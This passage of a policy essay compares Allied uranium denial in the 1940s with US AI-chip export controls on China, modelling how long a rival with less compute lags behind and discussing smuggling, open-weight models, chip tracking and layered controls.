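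The comparison depends mainly on how long a rival takes to build its own industry. Mines in Eastern Europe were supplying the Soviet Union with large amounts of uranium by 1947. China has been trying to make its own semiconductors since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC) still pays an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC to make a comparable chip, and reportedly gets only about a third as many working chips from each wafer.

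Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, made the most detailed case for the controls after the H200 decision of December 2025. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it could make. He calculated that even if Huawei made four million AI chips in 2027, ten times the highest public estimate of its 2025 output, it would produce only 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, down from 5 per cent in 2025. David Feith testified in June 2026 that Huawei's latest chip was still slower than Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

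McGuire and Feith both support the controls and rely on company roadmaps that may change. McGuire also believed that SMIC could not get beyond the "7-nanometre" generation of chipmaking, but the Asia Society describes a newer 5-nanometre process, though an expensive one. He was probably wrong about Chinese policy, too. He thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because the country needed every chip it could get, but in late 2026 Beijing was apparently still keeping out most of the much better H200s. Even so, the gap he calculated is so large that China could have ten times the share he expected and still be far behind.

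The Trust's contracts encouraged companies to mine more uranium, whereas controls on chipmaking equipment directly limit what a rival can produce. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that China could also have made far more high-bandwidth memory if its access to tools had been unrestricted.

### The quantity a rival needs

A bomb requires a certain amount of uranium, so once the Soviet Union had enough for its first reactors, the Allies could not stop it from building a bomb by holding much larger stocks. AI does not require a fixed amount of computing power. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 processors, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, which also cites estimates that the number needed for a leading model could rise into the millions by 2030.

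Uranium and chips also age differently. Uranium oxide keeps indefinitely, so the German stocks captured in 1945 were just as useful a year later. Data-centre companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and chips become outdated sooner. McGuire reports that the computing power used to train a leading model has multiplied by an average of 4.2 each year since 2018. At that rate, a stock of chips just large enough to train today's best model would provide about 24 per cent of the computing power needed to train the best model a year from now, and 6 per cent two years from now.

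Uranium that reached a rival could therefore permanently weaken a policy of denial, while a shipment of smuggled chips helps a rival for only a few years unless more follow. But the government restricting the chips also has to maintain its controls year after year.

The AI Frontiers commentary also faults the analogy because even one crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas a better AI model is just more useful than a worse one. This is a good argument against expecting chip controls to prevent a rival from having AI, but a weaker one against the controls themselves, because if every improvement has some value, so does keeping a rival a year behind. The Trust had less to gain from partial success, although restricting ore could still have limited the number of Soviet bombs.

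The commentary allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give its first owner a lasting advantage, in which case a short delay could be decisive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that if progress is gradual instead, the controls mainly cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market and leave room for Chinese competitors.

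### A rival with a tenth of the computing power

The Soviet Union could have saved uranium by switching to heavy-water reactors, but a country can make that saving only once. Every year, AI developers find better algorithms and training data that greatly reduce the computing power needed for a given result, which helps a rival that is short of chips.

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns every new method as soon as the leader does. The leader trains a model today using compute *F*. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be *F*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. The rival can match today's model once this reaches *F*/10. At that point *r*^*t* = 10, so the lag in years is *t* = log 10 / log *r*.

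Estimates of *r* vary widely. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that the compute needed fell about 3-fold a year. That study covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, of about 3-fold and 4-fold.

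In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that a year of better methods and data raised capability as much as a 6-fold increase in compute. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family shared a training recipe but used different amounts of compute. On average, the score rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models, better methods and data added a further 0.297 points a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e*^1.77 is about 6. The estimate depended heavily on which Llama family they used, and the full range was 1-fold to 50-fold.

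The MIRI post used models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several levels of ability, its author found the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decrease was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold a year.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Lag if the rival's compute stays fixed | Lag if both sides' compute grows 4.2-fold a year |
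|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's 2024 study | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

The 60-fold figure is the least reliable. A reader of the full post pointed out that its results for different levels of ability were wildly inconsistent. In the main analysis, they ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The author's best guess was 20-fold, which gives a lag of about nine months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, which makes the lag one year. Both guesses have very wide ranges.

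Two pairs of models show how much the lag can vary. According to IAPS, DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Part of that saving came from better chips. The MIRI post compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better on tests with about a tenth of the compute, but Alibaba already knew how it had trained the first.

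The calculation assumes that the rival knows every method immediately. Leading companies keep many methods secret, which would lengthen the lag, but a rival can shorten it by training its model on the output of the leader's model. The calculation also assumes that each side puts the same share of its compute into its largest model. A rival could catch up faster by concentrating its chips on one project, as the Soviet Union did with its scarce uranium.

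A further assumption is that new methods help small projects as much as large ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared an older type of model with the transformer, the design behind most current models. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and by a factor of 26 in one 30 times larger, though even the larger run was tiny by current standards. If this pattern holds generally, a rival with few chips gains less from each discovery and lags for longer.

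Growth in compute matters as much as the starting gap. If the rival's compute stays fixed while the leader's grows 4.2-fold a year, the rival falls further behind with each new model. At the 6-fold rate, the rival would match today's best model in 1.3 years but would need 2.1 years to match the model the leader trains next year. If the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's, it stays about eight or nine months behind.

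The last column of the table is the more realistic guide to China so far, because Chinese companies have kept adding chips. IAPS estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15 per cent. With that five-to-one ratio, equal growth and the 6-fold rate, the lag would be about six months. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be a coincidence, because so many values of *r* are possible.

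Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. The two findings are compatible because the report measures the gap in test scores and Epoch AI measures it in time. When many models do well on a test, models released half a year apart may differ by only a few points.

The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) observes that the debate over chip controls has shifted from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it. The paper argues that even a successful delay would achieve little, because a country gains more from using a technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first.

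### Copied models

Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied, so a rival can avoid the lag altogether if somebody publishes the leader's model. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can stop a model from spreading after its developer releases it openly. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A country with few chips could download a model that it would have taken much longer to train.

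A country that uses published weights still needs chips. Running a model once takes far less computing power than training it, but serving millions of users takes a great deal. IAPS adds that companies also need computing power for experiments and for producing training data, so a country that only downloads models would struggle to improve on them. It would also depend on others to publish their weights, and the companies with the best models mostly keep theirs private.

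### Detection and secrecy

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In this respect AI is easier to watch than the early Soviet bomb project, which ran a reactor in Moscow without American analysts knowing. Individual chips are much harder to track. They are small and legal to own in most countries, and radiation detectors can't pick them up. Estimates of how many reach China illegally differ by a factor of ten or more.

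Manufacturers could make chips easier to trace. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which each chip has its own identity. In the spring of 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Groves had no comparable way to locate a barrel of ore. But knowing about a facility helps only if officials interpret the evidence correctly, which American analysts failed to do with the Soviet calcium shipments.

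Secrecy helped the Allies until Hiroshima, because sellers did not know how valuable their uranium was and other governments had little reason to look for it. The United States lacks this advantage with chips because it publishes its limits. Nvidia could therefore design products just below them, and China could start planning for tighter ones. But publishing the rules also lets legislators and allies read them and object, whereas Belgium's parliament spent years arguing about a uranium agreement it had never seen.

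### Civilian uses and intrusive policing

The Allies could take nearly all the available uranium without much harm to anyone else, because its main civilian buyers were potters and glassmakers. AI chips have far more uses. Klyman and Piliero note that a country can run a nuclear power station without the processes needed for a bomb, but that peaceful AI can't be separated from harmful AI in this way. For example, a system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

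Some critics conclude that strict chip controls would require intrusive policing. Officials can monitor a nuclear power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity, but to stop only the dangerous uses of AI chips, they would have to know what people were computing. A government that knew this and controlled who could compute at all might use that knowledge and power against its opponents.

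Sastry and colleagues share some of this concern. They propose that governments leave small-scale computing alone, restrict chips only where acting after the harm would be too late, and review the rules regularly. They also propose developing ways to check how companies use chips without seeing private data. These limits would protect ordinary users, since very few people own thousands of data-centre chips. Export controls also depend mainly on who receives the chips and how many they get.

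Even so, officials sometimes have to ask about use. The American rental rule exempts recommendation systems, so somebody has to know what a customer is running. The protection for small users may also weaken over time. At the 6-fold rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 280 in two years. The government would then have to extend its controls to much smaller users or accept that they no longer covered that ability. Sastry and colleagues expect the controls to stop covering it, and want society to use the time gained to build defences.

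Because of these civilian uses, some writers prefer to compare chips with oil. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) makes this comparison in discussing American security policy, and IAPS notes that control of oil helped the Allies against Germany and Japan. Like chips, oil has many uses and needs constant resupply. But fuel is used up when it burns, while a chip can train many models for years. The American oil embargo of 1941 is also a warning, since it was one of the reasons Japan went to war.

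### What the suppliers want

Edgar Sengier wanted a good price for his uranium, and the Allies could pay it. Their interests differed over the amount, but the Trust didn't ask Union Minière to give up income, whereas American export controls require Nvidia to do so. McGuire estimates that China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Losing those sales gives the company a reason to lobby against the rules.

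Washington could in theory copy the Trust and buy the chips itself, but it would cost far more. Groves had $37.5 million for the Trust, while the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These companies already buy so much of the supply that they unintentionally deny chips to others, much as Groves's contracts with Eldorado left the British short of uranium. The H200 rules protect this arrangement by putting American customers first.

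The other similarity is dependence on allied governments. The Trust needed Belgium's consent, and Washington now needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan. Chatham House criticizes Washington for changing its policy too often for these partners to plan ahead. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that American controls have usually been stricter than those of allies in Europe and Asia, whose companies could then replace American suppliers. The Trust did not face that danger in the Congo, where the Belgian government could guarantee exclusive sales from the only important mine.

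### Whether a single control is enough

Chatham House objects more broadly that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing importance of putting AI to use. It would keep export controls but add limits on computing power for training, restrictions on what users can ask of a model, and checks on who rents access through the cloud. A rival would find it much harder to get around all of these at once.

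Hardware controls already work in layers to some extent. McGuire writes that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC unknowingly broke the rules by making nearly three million Ascend dies, the silicon pieces at the centre of Huawei's AI processors. The leak was comparable in scale to the uranium that Soviet teams found in Germany. But a processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is controlled separately. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which McGuire cites, estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of memory.

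Additional layers of control help only if a rival cannot avoid several of them in the same way. Besides buying ore, the Allies seized German stocks and restricted exports of equipment, but neither measure affected the mines in Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The extra layers that Chatham House recommends have a similar weakness. Checks on cloud customers and on the questions users send to a model apply to services that Western companies provide. A Chinese company that runs a downloaded model on its own chips would avoid both, so these checks would be most useful while such chips remained scarce.
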